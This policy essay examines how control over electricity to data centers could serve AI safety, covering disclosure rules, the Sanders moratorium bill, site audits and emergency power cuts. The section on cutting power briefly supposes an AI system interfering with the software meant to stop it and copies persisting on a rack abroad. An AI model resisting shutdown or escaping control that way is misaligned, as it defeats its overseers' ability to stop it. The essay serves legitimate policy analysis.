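Defenders of data centers say a large new customer can lower everyone's bills. If a utility has spare plants and lines, the new customer's payments help cover costs that other customers would bear alone. Latham & Watkins cites North Dakota, where electricity rates fell by nearly one cent per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, reportedly in part because of data centers. The firm adds that almost 70 percent of US power lines are more than 25 years old, so utilities would have had to spend heavily anyway.

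This argument is sound where there is spare capacity, but it doesn't help in PJM, which has been unable to buy enough capacity to meet its target. Latham & Watkins acknowledge that rates rise when a utility has to build new plants or lines to meet demand.

In *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, blames market rules for higher household bills. It argues that where generators earn capacity payments, as in PJM, forecasts of AI demand raise bills before the data centers are built, and that the same growth does not cause the same price shock elsewhere. The PJM auctions support the first claim. The Cornell estimate for Dallas is evidence against the second, because data centers raised wholesale prices there even though Texas has no capacity payments.

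ITIF accepts that sudden changes in a data center's demand can strain the grid, but considers this an engineering problem that doesn't justify bans or caps. It wants the industry to adopt a code of practice for smoothing demand, with better connection terms for sites that follow it. The code would help with sudden swings but do less about a shortage of power plants, unless those sites also agreed to use less power when demand on the grid peaks.

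## Whether control over electricity could serve AI safety

Lawmakers who restrict data centers mostly want to protect electricity bills, water and neighborhoods. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want governments to use similar powers to find out what the largest data centers are for, make their owners take precautions, slow construction, or stop a dangerous system.

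### Asking what a site is for

Under the mildest proposal, developers would get a large grid connection only after disclosing the site's owner and main customers, whether anyone will train leading AI models there, how the site guards against theft, and whether staff can shut it down. Technology companies currently face few requirements to disclose even the energy they use to train models, according to Brookings.

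Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, already has a separate rate for one kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining. The rate applies to mining at 50 kilowatts or more. If a customer gets a connection for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds within five years that the customer is mining cryptocurrency, the utility can charge more for the connection.

AI work is harder to classify. Brookings notes that specialist developers build many campuses and lease them to technology companies. The applicant may therefore not have a tenant yet, let alone know which models the tenant will train. The applicant's answers would also soon be out of date unless the owner had to update them whenever the main customer or the chips changed.

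### Offering speed in return for security

In 2025 IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the federal government would help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 GW by speeding up permits and helping to finance power plants, for example on federal land or next to retiring coal plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. IFP argues that AI companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and a company that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers might fall behind. Faster access to power would give all of them a commercial reason to spend more on security.

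This would make AI safer in one respect, since someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards. But a model that is well protected from theft can still be dangerous, and the plan is meant to increase American computing. The government also needs to be able to offer companies faster access to power, and federal land does not shorten the wait for turbines. IFP wants officials to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its priorities first in industrial supply chains. Until manufacturers expand production, that would mostly take turbines from other buyers.

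Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has offered a similar bargain for other purposes. Developers that meet the state's standards get faster permits, tax incentives and help from state agencies. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June 2026 to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). A state could add safety conditions to such an offer without creating a new process.

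### Limiting how much companies build

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, goes much further. It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress requires federal approval of AI products before their release. Congress would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share its profits, protect electricity bills and the climate, give communities a veto over data centers, and guarantee union jobs. A dispute over wages could therefore prolong the freeze for years, even after Congress had dealt with safety.

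The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI "at scale", as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. It treats connected sites under common control as one. Because it restricts the site rather than its grid connection, a developer could not avoid the restrictions by generating its own power. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which probably means every country now.

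Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill in March 2026 as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Before the November elections, WRTV considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

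Singapore limits data centers more gently. Its government decides how much capacity to allow and invites developers to compete for it. The latest round offers at least 200 MW, with more for projects that use new forms of green energy. A government worried about AI could favor the safest applicants instead, and raise the total as safety methods improve.

A one-year freeze on all growth in power would set computing capacity at the largest AI sites back by about nine months if owners replaced every chip with a newer one. Capacity at these sites has grown about 3.3-fold a year, of which better chips account for a factor of 1.4, so during the freeze it would grow only 1.4-fold. If the ban on "upgrading" also stopped owners from replacing chips, the setback would be a full year.

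Companies could then make up some of the time lost to a freeze. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, predicts that they would prepare power supplies for when construction resumed and do better research with the chips they had. It concludes that even a year-long freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months, and the arithmetic supports this.

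State moratoria take longer to have any effect because they usually exempt well-advanced projects. New York's does not apply to sites whose applications for certain state permits were already complete (Randolph 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*).

### Cutting the power in an emergency

The most drastic proposal would let a government cut power to a data center that it believes is running a dangerous system, such as one attacking other computer networks or one that its operators can no longer stop. Operators would normally stop a system through software. A capable system might interfere with that software, but a manual circuit breaker would still work.

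Utilities and grid operators already cut electricity to computing for reasons other than AI safety. Hydro-Québec can make cryptocurrency miners reduce their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak, at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off miners when electricity ran short. But the authority to cut electricity to dangerous computing would need its own law, with rules on who may give the order, on what evidence and for how long. Otherwise an official could threaten a company with a blackout for political reasons. The authorities would also have to know beforehand whether a hospital or bank depended on the same building.

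A shutdown order may have to cover the site's batteries, generators and turbines as well as its grid connection. Hackers can also attack electronic shutdown controls. The Triton malware, for example, was built to interfere with the safety systems of industrial plants.

Copies of the model are a bigger problem. The 5-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example fits in the memory of 35 B300 chips, which need about 110 kilowatts, including supporting equipment. A single rack in another country could therefore keep the model running after the authorities shut down a 1 GW campus. Operators already move AI work between sites for ordinary reasons. Brookings describes a trial in which an Oracle data center cut its power use by a quarter for three hours, partly by sending users' requests to other regions.

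Cutting off power would still reduce the scale at which an AI system could run. A 1 GW campus can run more than 4,000 racks of 72 B300s, so shutting it down could end a large training run or stop thousands of copies at once. That would seriously limit a system that needed many copies to do harm, but would not help much against a single stolen copy.

### Electricity and chips compared

| | Chips | Electricity |
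|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Poor in transit, good when thousands run together | Good for large grid customers, worse for sites with their own power |
| Excludability | Strong before delivery, weak afterwards | Strong at any time on the grid, weak off it |
| Quantifiability | Good | Exact for power, rough for computing |
| Concentration of supply | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Few, and much worse | Many, but often slow or costly |
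| Who has jurisdiction | The United States and its allies, with reach abroad | Many public bodies, each only on its own territory |
| How fast control takes effect | Months to years | Years for a refused connection, minutes for a disconnection |

Smugglers can hide chips in ordinary cargo, but a large cluster is hard to hide once it is running because it draws so much power. Monitoring electricity use is therefore most useful for finding chips that export officials have lost track of.

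Electricity remains excludable after a site starts running because it has to be supplied continuously. A utility can disconnect a site that has been running for years. A government can refuse to sell a chip, but it usually can't disable the chip after delivery.

Officials can count chips, but a meter reading gives only a rough idea of the computing behind it.

Large gas turbines are the closest equivalent in electricity supply to the chokepoints in chip production, since three companies, based in the United States, Germany and Japan, make most of them. But refusing to sell them to a country would also hurt its hospitals and factories, and the country could build solar farms or coal plants instead.

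Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's. A developer that can't get a grid connection has more choices than one that can't get Nvidia's chips. It can, for example, generate its own power, move to another grid or buy more efficient chips.

The US government can keep chips out of Abu Dhabi, but it cannot cut off power to a data center there. The UAE government can, and any other government can do the same in its own territory, even if it has no part in the chip supply chain.

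Refusing an export license stops the next shipment, but the buyer can use the chips it already has for several more years. Refusing a grid connection has no effect on computing until the site would have opened. Disconnecting a running site stops its computing within minutes if it has no backup power.

### A safety audit for every site above 500 MW

Suppose a state requires every new site with more than 500 MW of facility power to pass a safety audit before the utility switches on the supply. The auditors check who owns and uses the site, how well the models are protected, how the user tests them, and whether staff can shut the site down.

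The Texas audit of August 2026 also made a grid connection depend on a developer's answers, but the questions in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) do not cover AI models. By mid-September, the grid operator planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026).

Once the chips have arrived, each day of delay costs the owner of a 500 MW site nearly $10 million, based on the earlier estimate for a 1 GW site. A three-month audit that started when the site was finished would cost almost $900 million, but one done during construction would cost little more than the auditors' fee. Even a $20 million fee would equal only about two days of delay, so most developers would probably comply. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that a growing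 group of operators in Texas, including Skybox Datacenters and Mara, had committed to the governor's standards by August 10. Such promises are easy to make, however, and an AI company would find it harder to open its security and testing to outsiders.

A developer that wants 1.4 GW could **split the site** into three of 467 MW each. The state could count neighboring sites with the same owner as one, as the Sanders bill does, but the developer could put them 50 kilometers apart, or an AI company could rent them from three different owners. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the least portable kind of AI work because the chips have to stay synchronized. But training across several campuses already works, so 50 kilometers would be a small obstacle.

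A developer could also avoid the limit by building 499 MW. With B300s, that site could perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days, 15 times the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The state would do better to set a lower limit and add up all the power that one company uses, whoever owns the buildings.

A developer could avoid the audit by generating its own power, since the rule applies only to sites that connect to the grid. Few would leave the grid just to avoid a three-month audit, because off-grid power usually costs more. But developers who already planned to generate their own power, including some of the companies in the greatest hurry, would avoid the audit without changing their plans. The state could cover these sites by requiring the audit before a site may operate, wherever its electricity comes from.

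A developer could avoid the audit by moving to another state, but one that has waited three years for a connection would lose its place in the queue. A developer still choosing a site would lose nothing by going elsewhere, so the audit would have the most influence over projects that are nearly finished. Other states may not be much easier. Oregon's governor has asked regulators to pause environmental permits, and a Virginia senator has proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

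A developer could sue, and its best argument would be that the regulator has no authority over AI. That argument would be strongest if a governor or utility commission had acted alone. After the Texas order, E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* reported doubts about whether the state's commission could compel data centers to answer without new rules. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the commission to seek wider powers from the legislature in January 2027.

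If the legislature had passed the audit requirement into law, the developer would have to show that it conflicts with the state constitution or with federal law, such as FERC's authority over interstate transmission, to challenge it. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes that Congress state explicitly that its rules do not override stricter state and local ones. A year in court with idle chips would cost about $3.5 billion, four times as much as the three-month audit, so the developer might comply while suing.

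### Who would judge whether a site is safe

Energy regulators lack the expertise to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, so supporters of these proposals would leave that judgment to another agency. Utilities already handle electrical safety this way. They often wait for a building inspector's approval before connecting a new building, rather than inspecting the wiring themselves. An AI safety agency could issue a similar approval.

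That agency would need expertise and legal authority. If it had the authority to test models and ban unsafe ones, it might not need the utility. Controlling the grid connection would still help with enforcement, because a rich company may just pay a fine and carry on, but it can't run a data center without electricity.

Timing is harder to fix. A site gets connected once, while the models that run there may change several times a year. Auditors can check locks, owners and shutdown procedures before connection, but they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The certificate would have to expire regularly, and the state would have to be willing to disconnect a working site if the owner failed to renew it. That is a much bigger step than refusing to connect an empty building, especially if thousands of businesses rely on the site.

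### Harmless computing and sites abroad

Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects that the Sanders bill would also stop data centers that do work other than AI. AI made up only about a quarter of data center work in 2025, and ordinary cloud sites can exceed the bill's limits for power and rack density. Higher limits would spare most of them, since current Nvidia racks use more than 100 kilowatts, five times the bill's limit, and few sites above 500 MW do much besides AI. However, a power limit can't distinguish a model that designs medicines from one that designs weapons. An audit is better than a freeze in this respect because it can let harmless projects through.

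Refused projects may also go to places with weaker oversight. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, and Asterisk points out that construction continued elsewhere in the region, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The country that refuses a project also loses its influence over the site. This objection is strong against a limit in one small country, but weaker against one in the United States, which can also block exports of the chips.

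Sanders's export ban is meant to do that, but Asterisk argues that it would use up American leverage over chips to push labor and environmental priorities that have little to do with AI safety. A narrower bill could require only comparable safety rules of other countries. Either way, a limit on electricity at home would need chip controls to keep computing from moving abroad.

### Whether delay makes AI safer

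A delay helps if people use the time to make AI safer. Asterisk asks supporters of a moratorium what they would do with it, and suggests that Congress instead require tests of the most advanced models and protect whistleblowers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more favorable to slowing down. It argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but accepts that a particular measure's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits even when AI still poses serious risks.

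One drawback of a delay is a possible jump in computing when it ends. Nvidia was expected to ship chips equal to 23 million H100s in 2026. If American companies kept buying chips during a freeze and stored them, they could switch on a year's supply as fast as they could find power, and safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models. The jump would be smaller if companies cut their orders or the government raised its limits gradually.

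A freeze would also affect who leads in AI. Within the United States, it would favor companies that already had large sites, such as SpaceXAI in Memphis, over rivals still waiting for a grid connection. It would do so regardless of how careful those companies were, so it could either help or harm safety.

China would not catch up quickly in computing if chip controls held. After a one-year freeze, with Huawei producing chips at the rate expected for 2026, China would still have less computing capacity within its borders than a fifth of the American total. But if a tenth of Nvidia's yearly output went to Chinese companies because it could not be installed in the United States, China's total would more than double. The gap in models could also close faster than the gap in computing, since developers that are behind can copy published methods.

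The U.S. Senate bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in 2026 that they would favor a pause or slowdown if other countries joined. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* therefore argues that a better option is a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with international monitoring of data centers. Each country could then use its control over electricity to enforce the limits at home.

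Even people who want to slow AI disagree about joining the local campaigns against data centers. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, another LessWrong post, does not endorse a moratorium as good policy but supports accepting parts of one to build a stronger coalition. Masley, a blogger who has criticized misleading statistics about data centers, thinks the backlash could get more people to take AI seriously but doubts that it will improve safety on its own. If safety advocates help win a moratorium over water or electricity bills, they risk having officials lift it as soon as developers solve those problems.
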